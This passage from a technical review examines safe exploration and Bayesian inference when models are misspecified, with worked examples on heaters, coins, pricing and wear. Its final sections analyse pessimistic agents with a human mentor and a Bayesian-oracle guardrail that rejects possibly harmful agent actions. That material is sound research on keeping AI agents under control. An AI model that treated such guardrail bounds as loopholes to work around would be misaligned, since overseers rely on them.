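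*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the missing part by simulation. At each step, the algorithm generates random functions that pass through the readings so far, allowing for noise. Each function is a weighted sum of several hundred kernel copies. The readings determine the weights of the copies at measured actions, and the algorithm draws the others at random between −ā and ā, where the user chooses ā. It then drops some of the functions with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as B. In the experiments, it generated 1,000 functions and could drop slightly fewer than 80.

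The new assumption is that the norm of the true function and the norms of the simulated ones are independent draws from the same distribution, given the readings. Under this assumption, with confidence 1 − κ, B is at least as large as the true norm with probability at least 1 − γ. κ covers the chance that the simulated batch was unrepresentative. Every action is then safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). Tokmak and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and δ to 0.01, which gives about 89%. A user who wants the 99% that δ alone would give needs a much smaller γ, and so a larger B.

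An engineer has one machine with one fixed f, and nobody can sample from the process that produced it. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the simulated functions impose a prior on f and that their method is therefore essentially Bayesian.

Pythagoras' theorem shows how much this prior matters. If we ignore noise, the true function and all the simulated ones have the same interpolant s, so their norms can differ only because of their remainders. The simulated remainders come from the random weights, so doubling ā doubles their norms, whatever the readings were. The user no longer has to guess B, but she has to choose ā and the number of kernel copies, and these choices largely determine B when there are few readings.

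The experiments use 500 copies and ā = 1, so the average squared norm of a simulated function is about 167 before any readings, and a typical norm is around 13. Tokmak and colleagues point out that norms of up to 500 are possible, but with this average fewer than 2% of the functions can have a norm above 100. If the true norm were 100, the algorithm would very likely start with a B that is too low.

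In a test on 200 artificial functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm twice, well within the 10% that γ allows. But Tokmak and colleagues built these functions from random kernel copies, like the simulated ones, and gave them norms between 1 and 10, so the test did not include the hard case of a function much rougher than the simulated ones. They also ran 30 trials to tune the controller of a real pendulum, and none was unsafe. This is encouraging, but it is only one system. A firm with records from many similar machines could defend the shared-distribution assumption more easily, because it could compare its simulated functions with real ones.

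### Reading the norm off a trend

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the RKHS norm of f without assuming a distribution. They measure f on finer and finer grids and record how the norm of the interpolant rises. They prove that if f is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, the norm of the remainder (f minus the interpolant) shrinks at least as fast as some power of the grid spacing. They therefore fit a curve to the rising norms and extrapolate it to zero spacing. A variant adds up the expected future increases to estimate an upper bound.

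With up to 513 exact readings per function, the estimates were very accurate. For a sine wave whose true norm was 21.192 under one of the kernels, the first method gave 21.190 and the upper-bound method gave 21.288. Wenzel and colleagues write that the upper-bound method always gave a value above the true norm, but their published numbers contain one exception, a sine wave with an estimated upper bound of 4.49873 and a true norm of 4.49880. The shortfall is tiny, but it shows that the upper bound is itself an estimate and can fall below the true norm.

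The theorem describes the limit as the grid spacing approaches zero, so it doesn't establish how fine the grid must be before the trend is reliable. The fitted curve will miss a dip that fits between two grid points. Wenzel and colleagues accept that this makes their algorithms "to some extent heuristic". They compare them to the everyday use of the normal distribution for finite samples, which also relies on a result about a limit. Their theory also doesn't cover the squared exponential kernel, which many users of safe exploration prefer.

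A more basic obstacle for safe exploration is that the method needs noise-free readings on a dense grid over the whole range, including any unsafe part. An agent that could take those readings safely would not need a safe-exploration algorithm. The method suits functions that a computer can evaluate without risk. Wenzel and colleagues applied it to a chemical reactor controller that solves a slow optimization problem for each control action, which they aimed to replace with a fast approximation. They estimated a norm of 45.96, and the resulting error bound held at every point they checked on a 100-by-100 grid.

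### Controlling the share of unsafe trials

Conformal prediction methods adjust a model's uncertainty intervals based on its past errors. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* describes an algorithm that does this after every trial. The algorithm needs no assumption about the shape of f, but the user must accept that a fraction α of the T trials in a run may be unsafe.

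The algorithm keeps a running score a_t and updates it after each trial:

a_{t+1} = a_t + η(e_t − α′).

Here e_t is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η sets the step size, and α′ is a target slightly below α. An unsafe trial raises the score a lot, and a safe one lowers it a little. The score determines β. When the score is 0 or less, β is 0 and the agent treats its predictions as exact. β grows without limit as the score rises towards 1. At 1 or above, β is infinite, so the agent may use only the seed actions, which are known to be safe.

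This last rule keeps the number of unsafe trials under control. The score can only reach 1 through an unsafe trial that began with the score below 1, so it always stays below 1 + η(1 − α′). Adding up all the updates shows that the final score is a₁ + η(N − α′T), where N is the number of unsafe trials. Combining the two gives

N < α′T + (1 − α′) + (1 − a₁)/η.

The algorithm sets α′ so that the right-hand side equals αT. This holds however wrong the kernel is.

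Suppose a run has 100 trials, with α = 0.1, η = 1 and a starting score of 0. Then α′ is about 0.081. If the first trial is unsafe, the score rises to 0.92 and β rises to about 1.75. If the second is unsafe too, the score rises to 1.84, and the agent has to return to the seed actions for the next eleven trials. The whole run can have no more than ten unsafe trials.

But the guarantee does not ensure that any particular trial is safe. If the first 90 trials in this example are safe, the score falls to about −7.3. The agent could then take nine unsafe actions in a row before the score reached 1 and the algorithm returned it to the seed set. The total would still be under ten. A long safe record makes the algorithm less cautious, even if the agent is about to enter a region where its model is wrong.

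The algorithm also cannot guarantee a run without unsafe trials. It learns that its model is too optimistic only from an unsafe trial, so the application must be able to tolerate at least one. In a run of 20 trials, a single unsafe trial is already a rate of 5%.

The algorithm also assumes that the seed actions are safe and that the agent learns immediately and without error whether each trial was safe. A second version handles noisy feedback, but it needs a known limit on how often large errors occur, and its bound on the share of unsafe trials holds only with probability 1 − δ. Harm that appears weeks later would not enter the score in time. The guarantee is useful when a failure does little damage and the system can start again, as when a robot falls onto a mat. In a drug trial, which the paper gives as an example, a low average rate of side effects may be acceptable to the company, but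 it does little to protect the patient who receives the next molecule.

### A known margin of error

Another option is to let the true function f lie outside the assumed class and bound its distance from the class. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) assumes that some function with RKHS norm at most B is within ε of f at every action. f itself may have a norm much larger than B or lie outside the RKHS.

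This covers the sticking valve. A continuous function cannot match a jump of 1.2 °C exactly, but it can stay within 0.6 °C of it by passing through the middle, so with ε = 0.6 the jump no longer breaks the assumption. However, the engineer would give up a large part of her 2.0 °C limit.

When ε is known, Bogunovic and Krause widen the interval by replacing β with β + ε√t/√λ, where t is the number of trials and λ is the assumed noise variance. The extra term grows with t because all the readings may be off in the same direction, so averaging does not remove the error. At an action the agent has measured many times, the spread shrinks at about the same rate as the extra term grows, so the added width settles near ε. At actions far from the measured ones, the spread stays large, so the added width keeps growing.

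The purpose of this widening was to limit regret, the total shortfall between the best possible value and the values the agent gets. Bogunovic and Krause show that regret proportional to εT is unavoidable in general, so the agent may keep losing roughly ε per trial however long it runs. They also give an algorithm that achieves nearly the same regret without knowing ε.

Their problem has no safety threshold, and the agent may try any action at any time. Fiedler and colleagues mention this work and note that such schemes may sample unsafe inputs. Regret is summed over a run, so many good trials can make up for a few bad ones, but a single unsafe action violates a safety constraint. A safe version could take the lower limit of the widened interval and subtract another ε, since f can lie that far below its approximation in the class. The user would then need valid values for B and ε before the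 first trial, and ε would have to hold at every action, including untried ones.

### Why some assumption always remains

An agent with a finite number of readings cannot certify an untried action as safe without making an assumption. Any function that fits the readings and is safe at that action can be given a dip there, deep enough to be unsafe and narrow enough to end before the nearest measured action. The new function fits the readings exactly as well as the old one, so only an assumption can rule it out.

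The repairs treat the dip differently. LoSBO excludes it because it would need a slope steeper than L. Tokmak and colleagues assume that such a dip would give f a norm that is rare among their simulated functions. The trend-fitting method of Wenzel and colleagues assumes that no dip lies between the grid points, and the ε-margin assumes that any dip outside the class is shallower than ε. The conformal algorithm allows the agent to try a point in the dip and counts the failure afterwards. It therefore needs no assumption about f, but it cannot certify that any individual trial is safe.

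A sceptic could say that the repairs only replace one unknown with another. Tokmak and colleagues make a similar objection to LoSBO, arguing that its slope and noise limits are also unknown and that estimating a maximum slope is about as hard as estimating a norm. They are right about estimation, because samples can miss a narrow dip in the function and make both estimates too low.

But an engineer can draw on more than readings of f. Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should rest on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and connect to what they already know about their field. Suppose the action is the power of an electric heater and the safety value depends on the final temperature. The temperature rise per watt depends on the insulation, which the engineer can look up or measure separately to get L. The thermometer's specification gives her E. A colleague can check and challenge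 both numbers. Nobody has found a comparable way to bound the norm. In cases like this, replacing B with L and E is progress, even though the safety proof still depends on L and E.

The argument is weaker when the physical limit concerns something other than L. Engineers often know how fast a quantity can change over time, such as how quickly a room can warm up. L describes how much the outcome changes as the settings change, and for a controller the two can be very different. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a number a at every step. If the state starts at 1 and a is 0.9999, it shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. If a is 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. The state changes only slightly at each step, but the outcome differs enormously between two nearly identical settings on either side of the point where the system stops being stable.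 In controller tuning, one of the main uses of safe exploration, a slope limit that an engineer derives from well-behaved settings may therefore fail at the edge of the safe region.

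## Bayesian posteriors when no model in the class is true

A Bayesian engineer can spread her belief over many models, rather than commit to one limit such as B or L, and update it with each reading. If all of these models are wrong, the posterior usually still narrows around one of them as readings come in. She then ends up almost certain of a wrong model, without the lasting doubt that would reveal the mistake in the model class.

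### Why the posterior gathers on the closest model

Bayes' rule gives each model θ a posterior probability in proportion to

π(θ) · p_θ(y₁) · p_θ(y₂) · … · p_θ(yₙ),

where π(θ) is the model's prior probability and p_θ(y) is the probability it assigns to the reading y. For two models A and B, the logarithm of the posterior odds is therefore

log[π(A)/π(B)] + Σᵢ log[p_A(yᵢ)/p_B(yᵢ)].

The prior contributes a fixed amount, while the sum gains a term with every reading. If the readings are independent, the average term settles at D(B) − D(A), where

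D(θ) = E[ log p₀(y) − log p_θ(y) ].

Here p₀ is the true distribution, and E averages over readings drawn from it. D(θ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the truth, which is zero if the two match exactly and positive otherwise. If A has the smaller divergence, the odds in its favour grow roughly like exp(n·(D(B) − D(A))). The growth rate depends only on the difference between the divergences, so this holds even if D(A) is large.

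Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use an example with two models of a coin. One gives heads a 20% chance and the other 80%. They start with equal prior probability. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the posterior odds are 2⁴⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one, in favour of the 80% model. That model is closer to the truth, but it is still off by 20 percentage points, and further tosses will strengthen the belief in it.

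Suppose a fair coin is modeled as landing heads either 80% or 20% of the time. Both models are equally far from the truth, yet with even prior odds, 55 heads in 100 tosses favor the 80% model by about a million to one. More than a third of 100-toss sequences are at least that uneven in one direction or the other. A later run of tails can swing the posterior to near certainty in the 20% model.

Berk (1966) proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of models that depends on the class, the prior and the true distribution. If the class contains the true model, this set contains only that model. Otherwise it can contain several models, and the posterior may never settle on one, as with the fair coin.

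Later proofs cover much larger model classes. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that the posterior concentrates near the closest models in the support of the prior. Such proofs need extra conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives examples in which prior weight around the closest model is not enough for the posterior to concentrate there.

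### Close on the data, wrong about the danger

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures closeness only on the kind of data the agent collects. Suppose a heater overshoots by 0.8 °C at every dial setting up to 5, and by one degree more for each setting after that. The engineer's model class contains only straight lines, and the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The agent takes 33 readings at each of the settings 3, 4 and 5.

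The closest model is the flat line at 0.8 °C. Its divergence on these data is zero because it is correct at all three settings. With a flat prior, the 95% posterior interval for the overshoot at setting 8 runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9 °C. The true overshoot there is 3.8 °C, which exceeds the 2.0 °C limit. More readings at the same three settings would narrow the interval further.

If the agent also tried setting 8 and took equally many readings at all four settings, the closest line would instead rise by about 0.64 °C per setting and be wrong at every setting in the data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) captures this dependence by defining a model's divergence relative to how often the learner takes each action. An agent that stays in a safe region therefore ends up with the model that fits that region best.

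The divergence is also an average, so rare events have little influence on it even when they are disastrous. Suppose each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident and also produces an ordinary reading. One model puts the accident chance at 1 in a million and describes the readings perfectly. The other gets the accident chance right but overstates the standard deviation of the readings by 10%. The first model's divergence is 0.0059 and the second's is 0.0085. If the class contains only these two models, the posterior will eventually concentrate on the first, which understates the accident chance by a factor of 1,000.

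### Intervals with the wrong width

When the model class contains the truth, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem justifies treating a posterior interval as a confidence interval. For a well-behaved model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, the posterior is approximately normal and centred on an efficient estimate, and its width matches how much that estimate would vary across repeated experiments. A 95% posterior interval therefore covers the true value in about 95% of repetitions.

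Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a version for a class without the true model. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution, but its width no longer has to match the estimate's real variation. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, write the two covariances for n readings as

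posterior: V⁻¹ / n

estimate: V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

V measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves around the closest parameter value. J measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood at that value varies between readings. The two expressions agree when the model is correct, because V then equals J. They can differ when the model is wrong, and Kleijn and van der Vaart conclude that Bayesian intervals are then not valid confidence intervals.

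Suppose an engineer estimates a fixed quantity from n independent readings, assuming the noise has a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 3. Then V is 1 and J is 9. Her posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√n, but the standard deviation of her estimate is really 3/√n. The nominal 95% interval extends 1.96/√n to either side, or about 0.65 of the real standard deviation, so it covers the true value about 49% of the time. This coverage doesn't depend on n, so an interval from 10,000 readings is ten times narrower than one from 100 but still misses the true value about half the time.

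The interval can also be too wide. If she assumes a standard deviation of 3 and the truth is 1, the interval almost never misses, and a safe-exploration agent that relied on it would be needlessly cautious. Koers and colleagues point out that whether the interval is too narrow or too wide depends on the true distribution.

Errors shared between readings are harder to notice than a wrong standard deviation, which is easy to spot because the readings scatter more than they should. Suppose the engineer has the standard deviation right and takes ten readings on each of ten afternoons, but the weather shifts all of an afternoon's readings by the same amount. In the extreme case where this shift is the only error, she has ten independent pieces of information but treats them as a hundred, and her 95% interval contains the true value only about 46% of the time.

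Statisticians have ways to correct the width. BayesBag draws many new data sets at random from the original one, computes a posterior for each and averages them. When the new data sets are as large as the original, the averaged posterior's covariance is the sum of the two expressions above. In the example with standard deviations 1 and 3, this gives a variance of 10/n, close to the correct 9/n, and the interval's coverage is about 96%. If the model is correct, the variance is twice what it should be. In *Variational bagging*, Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025) replace each posterior with an approximation that takes less computation, which makes the method practical for large models, and prove a similar result.

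But these corrections concern the parameters of the closest model. In the heater example, every resampled data set still contains only readings at settings 3, 4 and 5, and supports a nearly flat line. The corrected interval at setting 8 would still lie around 0.8 °C.

### A part that wears out

Suppose a machine part has passed 199 trials. An engineer assumes that it has the same unknown chance p of failing on every trial, and her prior treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In fact, the part wears a little on each trial and will break on trial 200.

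The chance of 199 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁹⁹, so the posterior density is

200 · (1 − p)¹⁹⁹.

The posterior mean is 1/201, so the expected chance of failure on the next trial is 0.5%. The 95% upper limit u solves (1 − u)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives 1.5%, far below the true chance of 100%.

The engineer's estimate fell from 9.1% after nine trials to 1.0% after 99, and was lowest just before the part broke. The arithmetic is correct. If p is constant, each success is evidence for a lower p, but if the part is wearing, each success also brings it one trial closer to failure.

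Unlike the wrong noise level, this mistake can't be detected by any statistical test on the 199 results. A part with a constant chance of failure close to zero should produce an unbroken run of successes, and so should a part that lasts until trial 200. The engineer could only learn of the danger from other sources, such as the manufacturer's rated lifetime, an inspection of the part or the history of similar parts. With a model class that included wear, the engineer could at least use that information.

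Wear also undermines the common precaution of having an agent go back to its seed actions when it is in doubt. Sui and colleagues, like most later work, treat the safety value f(x) as fixed, so an action that was safe once stays safe, and the agent can return to it. If the seed actions wear out the part, returning to them only postpones the failure.

### Ordinary data that mislead a posterior for a long time

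The limit theorems describe what happens eventually. Grünwald and van Ommen examined how badly a posterior can behave before then, using simulated data and one of the most common models in statistics. The task was to predict a quantity Y from up to 50 input variables, of which only four mattered:

Y = 0.1·(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise.

The learner averaged the predictions of linear models with 0 to 50 of the variables, weighting each model by its posterior probability. All of these models assume that the noise is equally strong everywhere, which was true in the control experiment. In the other experiment, each data point depended on a coin toss. On heads, all the inputs and Y were exactly zero. On tails, the point followed the formula with twice the noise variance, so that the overall variance was the same as in the control.

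The points at zero seem harmless because they lie exactly where the correct formula puts them. The class contained that formula and was wrong only about the noise. Its closest model to the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence had the right four variables with the right coefficients.

In results averaged over 30 runs, the standard posterior predicted very well on the control data, but with the zero points its squared prediction error up to the hundredth data point was about three times that of the best model. The posterior put most of its weight on models with far too many variables, and it was overconfident, since the real errors were larger than the errors it implied. It recovered at large sample sizes, but this took much longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. In the control experiment, the extra candidates made practically no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect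 that with infinitely many candidates the posterior would never recover, but they have not proved this for linear regression.

A rough calculation partly explains this. A useless variable can fit some of the noise by chance. When there are many more points than variables, this fit raises the log-likelihood by about ½ on average in the control experiment and by about 1 when half the points are zeros. The prior's penalty for complexity is almost the same in both cases, so useless variables enter the model more easily when half the points are zeros.

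Grünwald and van Ommen's own explanation is the averaging of predictions. A mixture of several models can describe a blend of exact and noisy points better than any single model in the class. The posterior can therefore keep its weight on many poor models whose mixture assigns high probability to the data. Bochkina's (2022) review, *Bernstein-von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, describes the posterior in such cases as concentrating on the best mixture instead of the best model. The mixture gives good probabilities for whole data points but poor predictions of Y, the quantity the user wanted to predict.

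The experiment shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and write that the phenomenon needs further study in real data. When the easy points were only close to zero, the effect was smaller but persisted. With one widely used prior, the failure did not appear until they raised the share of easy points. Still, measurements that are exact in some conditions and noisy in others are not unusual. A machine that is switched off for half the day would produce similar data.

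### Tempering the likelihood

The remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to give the data less weight. They raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that the posterior becomes proportional to

π(θ) · [p_θ(y₁) · … · p_θ(yₙ)]^η.

This is called tempering. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and setting η = 0 leaves the posterior equal to the prior. In the rough calculation above, an η of about ½ would cancel the extra reward for useless variables. In a related experiment with powers of a single input, their method selected an η of about 0.4.

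The method, called SafeBayes, chooses η from the data by trying a list of values, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the points so far, and uses it to score the next point. The score is the average, over models drawn from that posterior, of the negative logarithm of the probability each model gave to the point. SafeBayes keeps the η with the lowest total score.

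The score used to choose η must come from a single model drawn from the posterior. Ordinary Bayesian model selection scores the averaged prediction instead, and when Grünwald and van Ommen chose η that way, it stayed near 1 and the problem remained. Scoring a single draw reveals when the posterior spreads its weight over poor models, because each of them predicts badly on its own.

In the main experiments, SafeBayes did nearly as well as ordinary Bayes when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong, although one of its four versions was not competitive. An earlier theorem by Grünwald guarantees convergence to the closest model, but only if the ratios between the models' probabilities are bounded and the user averages the posteriors from all earlier steps.

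The "safe" in SafeBayes does not refer to safety constraints, and tempering does not reveal a danger that the model class excludes. In the wear example, an exponent of ½ raises the expected chance of failure only from 0.5% to 1.0%, and the upper limit from 1.5% to 2.9%. SafeBayes would leave the posterior unchanged, because after an unbroken run of successes the models with the lowest p have predicted best, and the method would choose η = 1. It can correct only mistakes that have already reduced the model's accuracy on the data.

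SafeBayes does not necessarily give intervals the right width, because it selects the exponent for good predictions. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true one is 3, an exponent of 1/9 would give exactly the right width, but SafeBayes may select a different one.

### Acting on a slightly wrong prior

An agent that acts on its posterior also influences which data it sees next. In Thompson sampling, a popular way to act on a posterior, the agent draws one model at random from its posterior at each step and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. It therefore acts on a model with a posterior probability of 10% about one step in ten, and it explores more when it is less certain.

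Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved that a small error in the prior does limited harm. They assume that nature draws the environment from a true prior P while the agent uses another prior P′. The distance ε between the two is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Over H steps, the agent's expected total reward differs from that of an agent with the right prior by at most

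2 · H² · ε · B,

where B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. (It is not the norm bound of the earlier sections.)

At each step, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with probability at most about 2ε, which adds up to 2εH over the run and gives the first factor of H. The second factor arises because once the choices differ, the agent sees different data and can lose up to B on every remaining step, or HB in total. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that no bound of a smaller order is possible for the worst priors.

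This is reassuring for short tasks. With ε = 0.001, B = 1 and ten steps, the expected loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. With 100 steps, it is at most 20 out of a possible 100. From 500 steps on, the bound adds no information, because the agent cannot lose more than HB anyway.

The result is of little use for an environment that the agent's prior excludes, because the loss is an average over environments drawn from P. Suppose one home in 1,000 has a sticking valve and P′ gives such valves no probability. If the priors otherwise agree, ε is about 0.001 and the average loss is small. For a family with a sticking valve, the relevant distribution puts all its probability on a valve that P′ excludes, so the distance is 1 and the bound is 2H²B, which is more than the agent could lose.

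Simchowitz and colleagues had in mind a news website that recommends articles to a stream of new visitors, where serving a few visitors badly matters little. The bound also applies to total reward and doesn't ensure that every trial satisfies a constraint. One could count an accident as a reward of minus one million, but B would then be about a million too, and the bound would be useless unless ε were tiny.

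If the agent sees something that is impossible under its prior, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and defines no posterior. Simchowitz and colleagues let the agent use any distribution in that case, such as the original prior. This does not harm their average, because such histories are rare when ε is small, but the theory gives an agent in that situation no guidance on what to do next.

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) avoids an explicit prior but has a similar limit. Its method trains a model on past tasks to predict the next outcome from the earlier ones. At decision time, the model generates the outcomes the agent has not yet seen, and the agent acts on the completed sequence as if it were real. Repeated completions stand in for draws from a posterior. The paper proves that the model's prediction loss on past data controls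 the agent's average regret. This is useful because a user can measure that loss, but the result again concerns an average over tasks, and the proof that the completions are valid posterior draws requires a correctly specified model.

### Learning that confirms or defeats itself

When none of the models is true, long-run behavior can be very different from the well-behaved case that Simchowitz and colleagues describe for small errors in the prior. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out all the possible outcomes for Thompson sampling with two actions and two models. When the models recommend different actions, the outcome depends on which model is closer, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the data that each action produces.

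In the self-confirming case, each model fits best on the action it ranks higher. Suppose action 1 yields 5 on average and action 2 yields 3, with noise of standard deviation 1. Model A predicts averages of 5 and 1 for the two actions, and model B predicts 2 and 3. Each is right about the action it ranks higher and wrong about the other. If early luck leads the agent towards B, it increasingly takes action 2, and the results match B's prediction perfectly. Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to one of the two models and that both outcomes have a positive probability. An agent that ends up with B loses an average of 2 per trial forever.

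In the self-defeating case, each model fits worst on the action that would be best if that model were true. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that underestimates how strongly customers react to prices. Real demand at price p is 15 − 2p, plus noise, but the firm considers two models, 12 − p and 8 − p. The best price is 6 under the first model and 4 under the second.

| Price | Demand under 12 − p | Demand under 8 − p | Real demand | Closer model | Price it recommends |
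|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 8 − p | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 12 − p | 6 |

Whichever price the firm charges, the resulting sales figures make the other one look better, so the posterior never settles, however much data the firm collects. The two effects are equally strong in this example, so in the long run the firm charges each price half the time, although the lower price brings in 28 per period on average and the higher one only 18.

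If one model is closer to the truth on both actions, the posterior converges to it. Dai and colleagues list an average regret of zero for this case, but that holds only when the closer model also recommends the better action, and it may not. Suppose the real average rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. A model that predicts 0.9 and 1.0 is much closer than one that predicts 3 and 0, but it recommends the worse action. The posterior would converge to it, and the agent would take the worse action forever.

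These theorems cover very small model classes. For larger finite classes, Dai and colleagues give only sufficient conditions for the posterior to keep moving or to narrow to fewer models. They find that under mild symmetry assumptions, movement among all the models becomes less likely as the class grows, and the posterior should more often end up on a single model or cycle among a few. The endless switching also depends on the class being finite. Earlier work on the same pricing mistake found that beliefs converge when the range of models is continuous and the firm always chooses the best price under its current beliefs.

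Their analysis concerns reward, with no safety constraint, but the same patterns would matter for safety. If the higher price were a machine setting that breaks a safety limit, a self-defeating learner would keep returning to it, and violations would grow in proportion to the number of trials. A self-confirming learner could settle on a safe but poor setting, which would only reduce performance. It could also settle on a harmful one if the harm does not appear in the readings it uses to update its beliefs.

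## Widening the class until it contains the true environment

An engineer whose model class left out the sticking valve can add it, along with wear, sunshine and open windows. If she keeps adding possibilities, the class may become so large that it must contain the true environment. Her posterior would then no longer have to concentrate on the closest wrong model. Researchers have proved safety results for agents with very large classes like this. The proofs still assume that the true environment has positive prior probability, and a larger class makes the agent more cautious.

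### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent with a countable class of world-models. Each gives probabilities for the next observation and the next reward, which lies between 0 and 1. These probabilities may depend on the whole history, so the class can include wear, seasons and delayed effects. Cohen and Hutter's main example is the class of semicomputable world-models, which includes every environment that a computer program could simulate. They consider this class large enough to make it harmless to assume that it contains the true environment.

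At each step, the agent ranks the models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds a number β. It then follows the plan whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. Suppose five heater models have posterior probabilities of 60%, 25%, 11%, 3% and 1%. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first three, whose probabilities add up to 96%. All three predict a reward of 0.5 if it keeps the current gains. If it raises them, the first two predict 0.8, but the third, in which the valve sticks, predicts 0.1. The agent keeps the current gains because their worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.1. With β = 0.8, it would consider only the first two models and raise the gains.

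A very pessimistic agent would hardly explore on its own, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. Before each action, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour from its posteriors, and computes how much reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

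In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better, as in one example where the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time. But these results apply only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter note that no regret bound is possible in environments this general, because some contain traps that an agent cannot recover from.

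### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as the room reaching 40 °C. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or tell it that E is bad. Some program must be able to recognize E from the history, within the computing limits that define the class. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is then at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

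where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of one particular model in the class. This model, μ_E, copies the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.

Until E happens, μ_E and the true environment give identical predictions, so no data can change the ratio between their posteriors. If the agent considers μ_E, any plan that starts by causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or lets the mentor act. The agent is certain to consider μ_E whenever its posterior exceeds 1 − β. The remaining step in the proof is to show that the posterior of the true environment, and therefore that of μ_E, rarely falls far below its starting value.

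The theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing E, so the user has to trust the mentor not to cause it. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of E. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall to zero, so if the mentor once overheats the room and rewards continue, the data refute μ_E and the agent may overheat the room again.

E can also be harmless. Opening a window for the first time is an unprecedented event, and a β high enough to prevent simple disasters will also prevent harmless new events that are equally simple.

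### How far the true theory's posterior can fall

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same argument to build a guardrail, a check that rejects an agent's proposed action if it might cause harm. Each world-model, called a theory, gives a probability of harm for each action. The aim is to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

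The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. If the true theory generates the data, W does not rise on average. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and under the only rival theory the chance is 20%. The two theories start out equally probable, so W starts at 2. Heads raises the posterior of the true theory to 0.8, so W falls to 1.25. Tails lowers it to 0.2, so W rises to 5. The average of W after one toss is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, the same as its starting value.

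A positive quantity that does not rise on average has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior is such a quantity, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the theory's prior. This bound holds at all times at once, as a safe-exploration proof requires. The data need not be independent, so the agent's choices may influence what it sees.

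Bengio and colleagues then rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. Every theory with a posterior of α or more passes this test. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, and

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

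Using the highest probability of harm under any theory, rather than the average, matters when the true theory is in a minority. Suppose 100 theories have equal posteriors, and only the true one predicts that an action will cause a fire. The average probability of harm is 1%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit on the average would accept the action. A guardrail that applies the same limit to the maximum would reject it, because the true theory gives a probability of 100%.

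### How many theories can block an action

The bound requires a value for the true theory's prior, which is tiny in a very broad class. One common kind of prior assigns a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ to a theory that takes n bits to write down. Suppose the true theory takes 50 bits, roughly the length of six typed characters. Its prior is then 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. With δ = 0.01, α must be below about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸. More than 10¹⁷ theories could then have posteriors of at least α at the same time, and any one of them can block an action.

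Data will eliminate many of these theories, but not the ones that predict harm only from actions nobody has tried. One such theory is the true theory with an added clause that dial setting 7 starts a fire. If the clause takes k bits, the new theory's prior is 2⁻ᵏ times that of the true theory, and readings at other settings never change this ratio. Even when the true theory has a posterior near 100%, the fire theory can block setting 7 as long as 2⁻ᵏ is above α. In this example, that allows clauses of up to 56 bits, which is longer than the true theory.

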